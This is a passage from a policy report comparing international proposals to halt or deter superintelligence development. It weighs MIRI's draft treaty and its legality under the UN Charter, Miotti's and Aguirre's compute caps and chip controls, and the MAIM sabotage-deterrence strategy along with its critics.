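| Amending Article XII | Any party can block the change | The Council can make the change by consensus |

Under the September rules, other members could outvote the United States or China, and the permanent members would not have the vetoes they have at the UN. The two governments also couldn't widen Article XII on their own, which the November draft would allow.

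Scher and colleagues say they chose a smaller Council because of how power in AI is currently distributed and because the rules need to change quickly. A good argument for their choice is that a great power might refuse to join a body that could condemn its military operations by majority vote. A recusal rule would be a compromise, and the UN Charter already requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes. But in a council of two, recusal would leave one rival as the sole judge of the other, so the rule would only make sense after the Council had grown.

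### Whether international law allows it

The September version says its authors are "not well-versed in international law", and the legal claim is probably the weakest part of Article XII. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51. Article XII relies on self-defence.

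Members might have another legal basis for action against each other, because a state can consent to foreign military operations on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the Union the right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. But the Union's Assembly must decide to intervene, while Article XII of MIRI's draft allows one member to act alone. It is also debatable whether advance consent in a treaty would still count if the government objected at the time of the strike.

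Members could not rely on consent to justify a Protective Action against a non-party. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. If a treaty conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails. Members could agree among themselves that a Protective Action was not an act of aggression, but their agreement would not settle the question for a non-party they had attacked.

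Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and scholars disagree about how strictly to read this. Ian Brownlie, in *International Law and the Use of Force by States* (1963), argued for a strict reading that rules out acting before an attack. Derek Bowett, in *Self-Defence in International Law* (1958), thought the Charter had preserved an older right to act against an imminent attack.

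The classic statement of that older right came after British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada, in 1837. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Yoram Dinstein's *War, Aggression and Self-Defence* (first published in 1988) takes an intermediate position. It would let a state intercept an attack to which its enemy is already committed, but not attack because of a mere threat.

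Lawyers who accept some early action distinguish pre-emptive force, used against an attack that is about to happen, from preventive force, used against a danger that may arise later. Article XII uses the term "pre-emptive actions", but much of what it permits is preventive. Where the article mentions imminence, it refers to the start of an ASI project, and the harm could still be years away.

*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by experts under Michael Schmitt of how international law applies to cyber operations, uses a more flexible test that would help MIRI's case. It would allow a state to act if an attacker is clearly committed to launching an armed attack and the state will otherwise lose its chance to defend itself. MIRI can reasonably argue that the second condition would apply to ASI, because nobody could stop a superintelligence once it exists.

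The first condition is much harder to satisfy. A company that builds a data centre at home is not using force against anyone. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. By MIRI's account, the developers do not intend the catastrophe and would die in it with everyone else. This makes ASI development look more like a very dangerous industrial project than an armed attack. International law requires states to take care that activities on their territory do not cause serious harm abroad, but that duty does not give other states a right to bomb the facility.

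The argument would be stronger if a government wanted ASI in order to conquer other countries, since its project would then resemble a weapons programme. Even so, the precedent Yudkowsky cites weakens his legal case. Israel said it had destroyed Osirak in self-defence, to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter. Someone could believe that Israel was right to attack and still accept that it broke the law.

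A UN panel considered this problem in *A More Secure World* (2004), after the United States had claimed a broader right to act against emerging threats. The panel accepted that a state may use force against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop the attack and the force is proportionate. If the danger is not imminent, the panel wanted the state to take its evidence to the Security Council, because letting one state act alone would mean letting every state do so.

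Another possible defence is necessity, which can excuse a state that breaks an obligation because it has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. In 1967 British aircraft bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker outside British waters, to limit an oil spill, and no state protested. The case is closer to MIRI's problem than most military precedents because the danger came from an accident, but the target was an abandoned wreck at sea. Necessity cannot excuse aggression against another state, so it would be a poor defence for an air strike on a foreign data centre.

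The Security Council offers a better legal route. It can authorise force against a threat to the peace even without an armed attack, and it can bind states that have signed no relevant treaty. In 2004 it required every state to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. If the United States and China agreed on a halt, they could ask the Council to impose one on everybody. They would need nine of its 15 votes and no veto from Russia, France or Britain. Scher and colleagues cite the Council's power to use force as a precedent for Article XII, but the Council decides collectively, and Article XII would let a member of the agreement use force without the Council's approval.

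This route fails if a permanent member is the holdout or protects the holdout. The agreement's members would then have to choose between tolerating the project and acting illegally. A government that expected extinction would probably act anyway, and might be right to do so. But because the attack would be illegal, other states would be freer to condemn the attacker, impose sanctions on it or help its target defend itself.

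### Why MIRI states the threat openly

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement could leave all this unsaid, as similar agreements often do. They defend Article XII partly by arguing that deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences in advance. This matters most for a government that sees ASI as an opportunity, which would not stop for its own safety but might stop if it expected to lose the data centre. They also argue that explicit rules make abuse less likely, because other states can compare an attack with the conditions the attacker accepted.

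Yudkowsky makes a similar argument from history in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He mentions the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook the polite language of British warnings for weakness, and he thinks Saddam Hussein may have made a comparable mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990. The examples support plain speaking, but the warnings in both cases concerned invasions. A threat to bomb a country for something it does on its own territory may be harder to believe. A holdout that takes the threat seriously may shut down its project, or it may hide the project and protect it with air defences.

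Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as attacks. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if a particular use of force would be unlawful, a stated readiness to use it would be an unlawful threat. So if a strike on a non-party's data centre would be illegal, publishing the intention to carry it out may be illegal too.

Some parts of Article XII support the claim about limiting abuse better than others. Critics could hold a government to its public statement, the ban on annexation and the conditions for stopping. Yudkowsky wants force to be lawful and "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", and a published limit of 10^24 FLOP helps because a holdout can know when it has crossed it. But a holdout cannot know in advance what one frightened government will accept as credible evidence or call an emergency. The Council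 also could not condemn an American or Chinese strike unless the country responsible agreed.

In its *Summary* of the draft, MIRI adds that frightened states may use force with or without an agreement, and that the agreement aims to avert war by giving them alternatives such as inspections and a way to settle disputes. If states would use force anyway, Article XII mainly puts conditions on their attacks. But some governments would hesitate to bomb another country without a treaty's approval, and the article would make it easier for them to attack. Scher and colleagues do not estimate how many governments belong in each group, which would be hard to do before any government had become as alarmed as the draft assumes.

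## ControlAI's treaty proposals and Aguirre's Keep the Future Human

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a training limit of 10^24 FLOP two years before MIRI did. The draft includes no penalty for a country that stays out. Andrea Miotti worked at the AI company Conjecture at the time and now runs the campaign group ControlAI. His later proposals are harsher on outsiders.

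### The 2023 treaty

Members would ban civilians and armed forces from developing, transferring, possessing or using AI systems above the limit. Members would also regulate systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, and ban human-level AI and ASI regardless of how much compute they used.

Miotti does not specify who should join first. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second ratification, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states. Miotti's rule makes the treaty easy to bring into force, but the first two members might have no AI industry to halt.

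A state that stayed out of the treaty would lose very little. Members would have to report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips, but they could still sell chips to anyone. Article VII aims to have the benefits of safe AI "distributed globally", so it would not reserve them for members. The only real loss would come from the ban on use, which would prevent foreign companies from legally selling models above the limit in member countries. That would hurt a commercial developer but not a military project.

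Members would also report suspected developers of dangerous AI to the UN Security Council and "investigate credible threats". This is the closest the treaty comes to coercion, because the Council can impose sanctions or authorise military action. But the clause covers any "individual or group" under suspicion and does not mention governments, and a permanent member could veto any response. The nuclear equivalent worked to some extent in 2006, when the International Atomic Energy Agency reported Iran to the Council, which imposed sanctions later that year. The agency had inspectors in Iran who supplied the evidence. Miotti's treaty would leave the creation of an agency to later negotiations, so at first the Council would have to rely on information from national governments.

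Until then, each member would decide for itself how to enforce the treaty. Article V requires "appropriate measures", which is most naturally read as a duty to enforce the ban at home, since the rest of the article concerns inspections and hardware on members' own territory. A determined government might stretch the phrase to cover sanctions on an outsider, or even an air strike. Article IV is also domestic and would oblige members to prepare and test plans for stopping a training run quickly or withdrawing access to a dangerous model. Members would settle disputes with each other by negotiation or "other peaceful means". A member could leave on six months' notice, half of what MIRI requires, and keep all its chips.

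Miotti gives no reason for leaving out penalties. He modelled parts of the text on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both restrict some sales to outsiders, but he did not copy those restrictions. He may have seen the draft as a starting point, since he called it a template, and a collaborator who posted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for further work to strengthen it.

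### A Narrow Path

*A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan from 2024, explicitly mentions states that refuse to cooperate. In Phase 0, countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from building ASI for 20 years. In Phase 1, they would create international institutions strong enough to survive "rogue development by state and non-state actors". Phase 2 would develop the science needed to build powerful AI under human control.

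Phase 0's national laws can stop a country's own companies but not "anyone", and the institutions meant to withstand a rogue state arrive only in Phase 1. According to *Local Detours on A Narrow Path*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, Phase 0 would also rely on an international treaty. The treaty would narrow this gap only if the states most likely to race signed it.

The executive summary does not mention force or name a first member, a penalty for staying out or a body that would impose one. It argues for agreement on the grounds that the response should be "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed with all the dangers that come from that". This is a good argument against one country policing the world by itself, but it leaves open what the others should do about a government that will not coordinate. The critique similarly complains that the plan "mostly abstracts away from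 the messier issues of political enforcement and incentives".

Readers of the plan raised objections that are relevant to holdouts, although most were thinking about domestic enforcement. One worried that cloud providers and AI developers would hesitate to use a kill switch on their own systems, because a shutdown would cost them money, and suggested giving the switch to the regulator. Neither arrangement would cover a data centre in a country without the rule. Another reader doubted that monitoring large data centres would stop progress in algorithms.

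A third reader objected that the ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems was too unpopular to enact. The plan's authors replied that the ban covers only systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation, and leaves most software alone. The reader answered that this still includes nearly all useful AI, such as ChatGPT. If he is right, members would give up a lot of ordinary commercial activity, and each such rule makes staying out more advantageous.

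### Keep the Future Human

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would leave far more AI development legal than MIRI's proposal. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s. An outsider with that many chips would need almost four months to reach the training cap.

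A higher cap gives states less reason to stay out, but it leaves less margin as algorithms improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He concedes that a cap "would not be a useful one for very long" if the same held for the most capable systems. At that rate, in about seven and a half years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run at his cap today. His proposed agency could lower the cap in response, but only for its members.

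Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* give the most detailed account of enforcement, in an example implementation. The United States would go first. Citing national security, its government would ask companies to stop new training runs above the cap if the companies are based in the country, do business there or use chips manufactured there. Read literally, the last condition would cover few chips, because TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan. It would cover many more if it included chips that American companies design.

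Washington would then urge other countries to follow and indicate that its pause "may be lifted should they choose not to comply", so the penalty for refusing would be a renewed AI race.

This threat can work in the two-state game described earlier. A rival that puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% gains from building only as long as the United States halts, so it does better to halt too if it is sure the United States would notice it building and resume in time.

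Whether a rival can be sure that the United States would resume depends on how dangerous the United States thinks a second project is. In the same game, a United States that put the risk at 30% would do better to resume if its own project added no danger, but to stay paused if its project added as much danger as the rival's. A rival that expected it to stay paused would keep building. The threat to resume is therefore least believable from a government that thinks its own project could cause the catastrophe.

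In the next stage, the United States, China and any other countries with advanced chip factories would negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That group would include South Korea and Taiwan, whose participation raises the same diplomatic difficulty as in MIRI's proposal. It would not obviously include the Netherlands, which makes the essential chipmaking machines rather than the chips. In *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human that argues for the caps, Aguirre adds a precondition: "At least China and the US must independently decide" not to build superintelligence.

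Members would use export controls to deny high-end hardware to countries outside the agreement, and could themselves get technical help with managing their AI systems. Members would also ban the deployment of any model above the cap, so outsiders would lose customers. A company in a member country could not get round the ban by training a small model on the output of a large foreign one, because the computing used for both would count towards the cap.

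Each government would run its own export controls. The agency and its members would agree on computing limits, which would then "take legal force in the signatory countries". Aguirre does not give the agency power to punish a non-party or describe further sanctions for one that builds anyway. He says in a footnote that national governments could enforce the agreed rules themselves, as they do under many treaties.

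### Control through the chips

Aguirre hopes to automate much of this enforcement by building it into the chips. A chip could be designed to work only with regular permission from a "governor", which by default would be the company that sold it. The governor could license a small amount of training at a time and then withhold the next licence. It could also limit which chips connect to each other, which would keep clusters small.

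The governor could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds would show that the chip was at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggled chip could not pass the test for a site on another continent.

If such controls worked, they would fill a gap in MIRI's export rules, which don't affect chips an outsider already owns. Aguirre thinks they could prevent cheating by companies, private groups "or even countries". He also believes the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, though he expects a robust one to need new generations of chips.

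A government that planned to stay out would have strong reason to refuse the software update that turned the controls on, and to buy or make chips without them. The controls would not cover the chips Huawei supplies to China. The governors would by default be mostly American companies, so the system could put pressure on a small country that rents or buys American chips but would not restrain the United States if it refused to halt. Aguirre suggests that several governors could share control, with the chips requiring signatures from a minimum number of them. This would make it harder for Washington to use the system on its own against other countries, although a group of governments might take longer to agree to cut anyone off.

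### Attacks as a danger rather than a remedy

Aguirre does discuss sabotage and military attack, but as consequences of an AI race. He expects that if one power seemed close to a decisive breakthrough, the others would be "highly motivated to either obtain or destroy such a capability". They might begin by sabotaging training runs or attacking chip factories. He thinks the attacks would stop only when everybody had lost the ability to race or to attack, and that either outcome would probably mean a catastrophic war.

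MIRI would permit some of these acts as Protective Actions. It hopes an agreed rule and a narrow target would keep them limited, but Aguirre's account gives a reason to doubt this would work against a strong opponent. A holdout would have the same motive to strike back whether its attackers were rivals in a race or parties to a halt. Aguirre lists "external force" among the ways a race might end, but does not develop it into a proposal.

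In a footnote to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre observes that armies have no cloned or genetically engineered soldiers because they chose not to create them, not because others prevented them. He thinks the record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great", so he puts his hope in persuasion. The United States and the Soviet Union moved towards arms reduction once they understood that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered attack disastrous for the attacker, and he would like governments to see the AI race in the same way.

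This is a sensible reason not to plan a war against China or the United States, but it applies much less to a smaller country, which others might well be able to stop. For smaller countries, Aguirre relies on export controls and locks built into the chips, and he does not explain what members should do if both fail.

### Miotti's later, harsher terms

In a June 2026 essay in the magazine *Persuasion*, Miotti named export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as ways to deal with non-participants. Only intelligence cooperation has much of a counterpart in his 2023 treaty, whose members would share information about dangerous AI development. It is also the most useful of the three for finding a hidden project. Export controls and sanctions would add a penalty for governments that stay out.

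Miotti also co-wrote a coalition agreement, which eva b presented on the forum LessWrong. Its penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and full economic isolation. The 2023 treaty contains none of these steps. The newer agreement may include them partly because it does not assume that most countries will join at the start, so it needs a way to push them to join.

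### What an unstated threat leaves open

Leaving out force has practical advantages. A government could join Miotti's 2023 treaty without promising to tolerate air strikes, which matters to neutral states and to Japan, whose constitution renounces war. The treaty also avoids the legal problem of threatening an unlawful attack, and its supporters could argue for it without a debate like the one that followed Yudkowsky's TIME essay. MIRI, by contrast, holds that a threat deters best when everyone knows about it in advance.

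But a treaty that does not mention force does not forbid it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause on military action, and Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor even though Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections. If sanctions on an AI project failed, members of a treaty with no clause on force would be as free to attack as they were before, and subject to the same international law. The treaty would not include MIRI's written conditions on annexation, public explanation and when to stop.

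A holdout would know this too, and might fear an attack that no treaty mentions. The earlier game gives a rough idea of how likely an attack would have to seem to deter it. A government that puts the risk at 2% gains 8 by building while others halt. Suppose that sanctions would reduce its payoff by 5, and that a strike would end the project without doing any other damage. The government should then give up the project if it thinks the chance of a strike is above 37.5%. If sanctions would reduce its payoff by only 2, the chance has to be above 75%. These numbers are illustrative, but a plan with weaker sanctions depends more on a threat of attack that it doesn't mention.

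## Superintelligence Strategy: deterrence by threat of sabotage

Aguirre fears that an AI race would lead rivals to sabotage and bomb each other's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect much the same, but they think the prospect of such attacks could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

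*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on deterrence by threat of sabotage and does not ask any government to sign a halt. The idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

Unlike a treaty, MAIM doesn't divide countries into members and those that refuse to join, so every superpower is a possible target, including the United States. It would also stop much less AI development than a halt plan. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter a bid for dominance but leave ordinary AI services alone, and they urge the United States to make more of its own chips and keep competing.

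### Why they expect sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium. They expect armed forces to want the capabilities it would forbid, such as advanced hacking. If governments signed a treaty they couldn't verify, each would suspect the others of secret work and carry on with its own. They conclude that such a treaty needs a threat of force behind it. This criticism applies directly to Miotti's 2023 treaty, but much less to MIRI's draft, which has inspectors and Article XII.

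*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument for MAIM and answers its main critics. It first argues that a state with sole control of ASI could invent new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. That state's promises of good behaviour would not reassure anyone. Russia, for example, would not rely on an American promise to use ASI only peacefully.

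Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to ASI is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A country only a few months ahead when this began might soon have a lead that others couldn't close. The developers might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would give even their allies a reason to intervene.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states also have the means to sabotage AI projects. A leading project needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and too hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all of this would take so much time and money that the project would fall behind.

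Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that they cannot tell whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. A commenter who defended *Superintelligence Strategy* admitted that it could have been clearer, and said MAIM was both: states already have the motive and the means to disable each other's projects, and they should agree to keep things that way. In an appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks.

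If MAIM is a prediction, there should be some sign of it by now. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why states have not gone beyond export controls to stop each other's AI progress. A defender could answer that nobody has started an intelligence recursion yet, or that successful covert sabotage would stay secret. Neither answer is unreasonable, but both make the prediction hard to test before it matters.

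### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a series of steps that each side can climb as a dispute gets worse. Hendrycks and colleagues describe five.

1. Espionage, to find out what a rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, to slow the project down without an open confrontation.
3. Overt cyberattack, which the rival would notice.
4. Kinetic strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary.
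5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The steps give the rival several chances to back down. They also let the attacker, who does not know which measure will work, start with a mild one.

Unlike MIRI's Article XII, the MAIM ladder has no economic steps, and its last step extends beyond AI projects to whatever the rival values.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend the threat as a form of self-defence. When critics at RAND, a US research organisation, called it "unilateral and coercive", the two replied that the phrase better describes a bid for total dominance, and that such a bid can count as an act of war. Their argument may persuade a government that already believes ASI would give its owner that much power, but it has the same legal difficulty as Article XII.

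### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff would not stay stable on its own. They worry that a government might mistake a limited attack for the start of a war, or disable a harmless data centre. They therefore want states to discuss the escalation ladder openly, so that everyone knows in advance what each step means.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that companies build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would harm fewer civilians. A strike would then do less damage to the attacker's reputation, which would make it easier to order.

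Transparency is meant to help states distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones. The threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on spies alone. Superintelligence Strategy suggests checking where chips are and using AI systems to help inspect data centres. An AI inspector might be able to confirm that a site was following the rules without revealing its owner's secrets.

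States would also have to avoid protecting their projects too well. If one government put its chips in deep bunkers, the others could no longer threaten those chips, and might attack before the bunkers were ready. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar restriction in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles. But AI companies also have to guard against theft, and better security against thieves will often make sabotage by a foreign intelligence service harder too.

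### Terrorists and other rogue actors

Deterrence works poorly against terrorist groups, which have no leading AI project to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose a separate nonproliferation policy to keep dangerous AI out of such groups' hands. They worry mainly about people who use AI to help make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Such people would not have to train a frontier model if they could steal one or misuse a commercial service.

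The first of the policy's three parts is chip security, which treats advanced AI chips rather like the material for nuclear weapons. Governments would license exports, track where the chips go and require owners to report resales. Chips could also check their own location, as in Aguirre's proposal, although Hendrycks and colleagues present this mainly as a defence against rogue actors and not as a way to enforce a cap.

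The second part is to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The third is to make AI services refuse dangerous requests and to check the identity of customers who need access to sensitive capabilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to cooperate on nonproliferation even while they threaten each other's AI projects. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted nuclear weapons to spread. Nonproliferation is the most widely accepted part of the strategy, and Wildeford and Delaney, who reject MAIM, support it. However, it does little about a state that refuses to take part, since a government that can make its own chips does not need to smuggle them.

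### What a deterrent needs

Most of the criticism concerns deterrence between states. David Abecassis, who later co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence in his MIRI essay. The first three refer to a red line, the act that triggers the response.

| Condition | MIRI's view of MAIM |
|---|---|
| A rival cannot reach its goal without crossing the red line | Doubtful, since progress towards automated research is gradual |
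| Others can monitor the red line | Doubtful, since even developers cannot predict what a new model will be able to do |
| States can communicate the red line clearly | Not yet, since the paper does not define it precisely |
| The rival believes that the threatened attack would work | Doubtful, since sabotage would probably only cause delay |
| The rival believes that the attacker would go through with it | Uncertain, though climbing a ladder may demonstrate resolve |
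| The threatened cost is larger than the gain | Doubtful, unless the attacks spread beyond AI |
| The rival weighs costs and benefits | Uncertain, since fear or ambition may lead to greater risks |

Wildeford and Delaney make a similar comparison with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch unmistakably crosses a red line, early-warning systems can detect it, and the victim usually knows who attacked. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive to strike back, and the retaliation would almost certainly succeed. They think MAIM doesn't reliably have any of these features.

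Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this comparison irrelevant. A state that sabotages an ASI project is not retaliating for an attack, so it does not need weapons that can survive one. The target also does not have to know who was responsible, because an anonymous attack would still set the project back. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. These corrections are fair, but MAIM still needs a visible red line and an attack that works.

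### A rival with little to lose

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published a week after *Superintelligence Strategy*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a state from pursuing ASI. The state would lose its project whether it gave it up or rivals sabotaged it, so it might as well try.

In the two-state game from the beginning of this report, a government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% gets 0 if both sides halt. If it builds and the other side wrecks its project in time, it also gets 0, minus the money it has spent. Any real chance of success therefore makes building more attractive than halting, unless the project is very expensive or the attack does wider damage.

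Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its attempt will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that the attempt will do it more harm than good. Sabotaging an AI project is a form of denial. He thinks it is too weak a deterrent, because a country that hopes for world dominance will put up with a delay. A stronger threat would have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets outside the AI industry, and would be more likely to lead to war.

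Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival goes ahead. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If states tied their threats specifically to an intelligence recursion, the rival might choose a slower and safer method. And if it ignored every warning and refused to negotiate, other states would know what it intended and could justify stronger action. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state that expected all this would still race.

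The reply reduces MAIM's goal to slowing the race and making it less reckless. That would still be worthwhile, but it would not give supporters of a halt what they want. MAIM would also still depend on the upper steps of the escalation ladder, because a determined rival will want to know what the "stronger action" would be.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Rehman and colleagues also doubted that an attacker could do enough damage. Mazarr later summarised their view in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground.

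Abecassis expects cyberattacks to cause delays too, because developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, where participants play the roles of governments in an AI race, he has often seen the United States and China secretly sabotage each other while both continue more slowly. He has not yet seen an exercise in which attacks stopped AI development, though he admits his sample is small.

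Hendrycks and Khoja answer most of this by pointing to the size of frontier projects. They argue that a project that needs so much hardware in one place cannot easily hide or disperse, and that it falls behind if it tries. The two sides are partly counting different things. A country may have hundreds of sites with AI chips but only a few that could train its most advanced model. An attacker might cause a long delay by hitting those few, depending on how quickly the project could move to the remaining sites.

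The threat of sabotage would probably restrain China more than the United States. American companies own far more computing power than Chinese ones, so a sabotaged American project would have many more places to move. Chinese leaders might conclude from this that they would have to attack early or on a larger scale.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will agree to keep their computing power concentrated and visible, even if new methods make this unnecessary. This would preserve the threat of sabotage, but each government would have to deliberately leave its most valuable technology exposed to attack. A government would do so only if it feared its rival's project more than it wanted to finish its own.

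The reader who defended the paper also pointed out that a rival worries about the gap between the two countries, not the absolute level of either. Stealing the leader's model would therefore count as a kind of maiming attack, since it would close the gap. Theft helps if the danger is dominance by one country, but it makes things worse if the danger is that nobody can control ASI, because two governments would then have a dangerous system.

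### Whether rivals could see it coming

Jason Ross Arnold gives the most detailed version of this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He expects intelligence agencies to watch chips, data centres and total computing power because these are the easiest to see. But much progress comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than its leading American competitors, and senior US officials admitted they were surprised.

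Arnold identifies three more difficulties. Progress may be too fast for spies to report it in time. Intelligence agencies would have to monitor many companies at many sites, including at least a dozen developers of leading models in the United States alone. Spying could raise tensions, because an agent who checks a rival's progress can also steal its methods. A government that expected sabotage might spread false information to make its programme look less advanced.

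Either kind of error could be serious. If the United States saw China stockpiling chips and assumed it was close to ASI, it might attack what was really a national cloud computing service. If it missed an important new algorithm, China might gain the dominance that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent. Most governments would see the second error as worse, so Arnold expects frightened leaders to act on weak evidence.

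Hendrycks and Khoja replied in the same magazine, which Hendrycks edits. They agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to ASI rather than MAIM. Without MAIM, they argue, countries would still misjudge each other's progress, and an uninformed rival might prefer all-out war. MAIM at least includes plans for inspection and regular communication.

But a government that has publicly promised to sabotage a dangerous AI project will come under pressure to act on an uncertain report, and its rivals will have a new reason to hide their work. Inspections would help with both problems, but only once both sides accepted them.

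### Where the red line is

Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem. If the United States moves towards superintelligence in many small steps, no single step looks serious enough for China to risk a war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that *Superintelligence Strategy* names a red line, the intelligence recursion. They think sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems were designing the next generation without human help.

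Abecassis objects that this line comes very late. AI systems already help with AI research and will gradually take over more of it, so a developer that kept a few people involved could claim that it had not crossed the line. He also thinks a recursion might finish before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in most projections, it would take months or years.

How a rival can use the escalation ladder depends on who is right about how long a recursion takes. If it takes a year, the rival can try each step in turn and wait for a reaction, but if it takes three weeks, the rival has to start near the top or do nothing.

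Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has shut down the US power grid. This suggests that vague threats can work, though rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Such an attack would also be sudden and visible, whereas automated research would grow gradually inside a company's offices.

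### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

A government considering an attack also has to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Most people also regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage.

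In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the US think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney restates MAIM as three claims about China. The first is that Beijing will recognise the threat from American ASI, which he gives a probability of about 70%. The second is that China would then resort to sabotage. The argument requires all three claims to hold. If each had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three holding would be only about a third.

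Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments learn more about ASI. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that intelligence agencies and military cyber units need little persuasion to spy on rivals and prepare ways to disrupt them, since that is already their job. This makes the first two steps of the ladder believable, but it gives much less support to the upper steps, where a head of government would have to accept the risk of war.

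### Resilience as an alternative

Rehman and colleagues feared above all that MAIM would make a crisis more dangerous, and warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would study the other's AI programme for signs of a breakthrough, and might misread those signs and attack.

After Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, Mazarr proposed a Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep up with the other's progress, gather better intelligence, and prepare its society for accidents and attacks involving AI. The United States would also disperse, hide and defend its AI infrastructure, which is almost the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

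Mazarr thinks that mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first. MAIM would instead make striking first the central policy. His alternative relies on ASI arriving gradually and unevenly, with strong abilities in some fields and weak in others, so that no country suddenly gains an overwhelming lead. He reports that neither American nor Chinese leaders currently seem to expect such a sudden lead. If an intelligence recursion did give one country that lead, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep.

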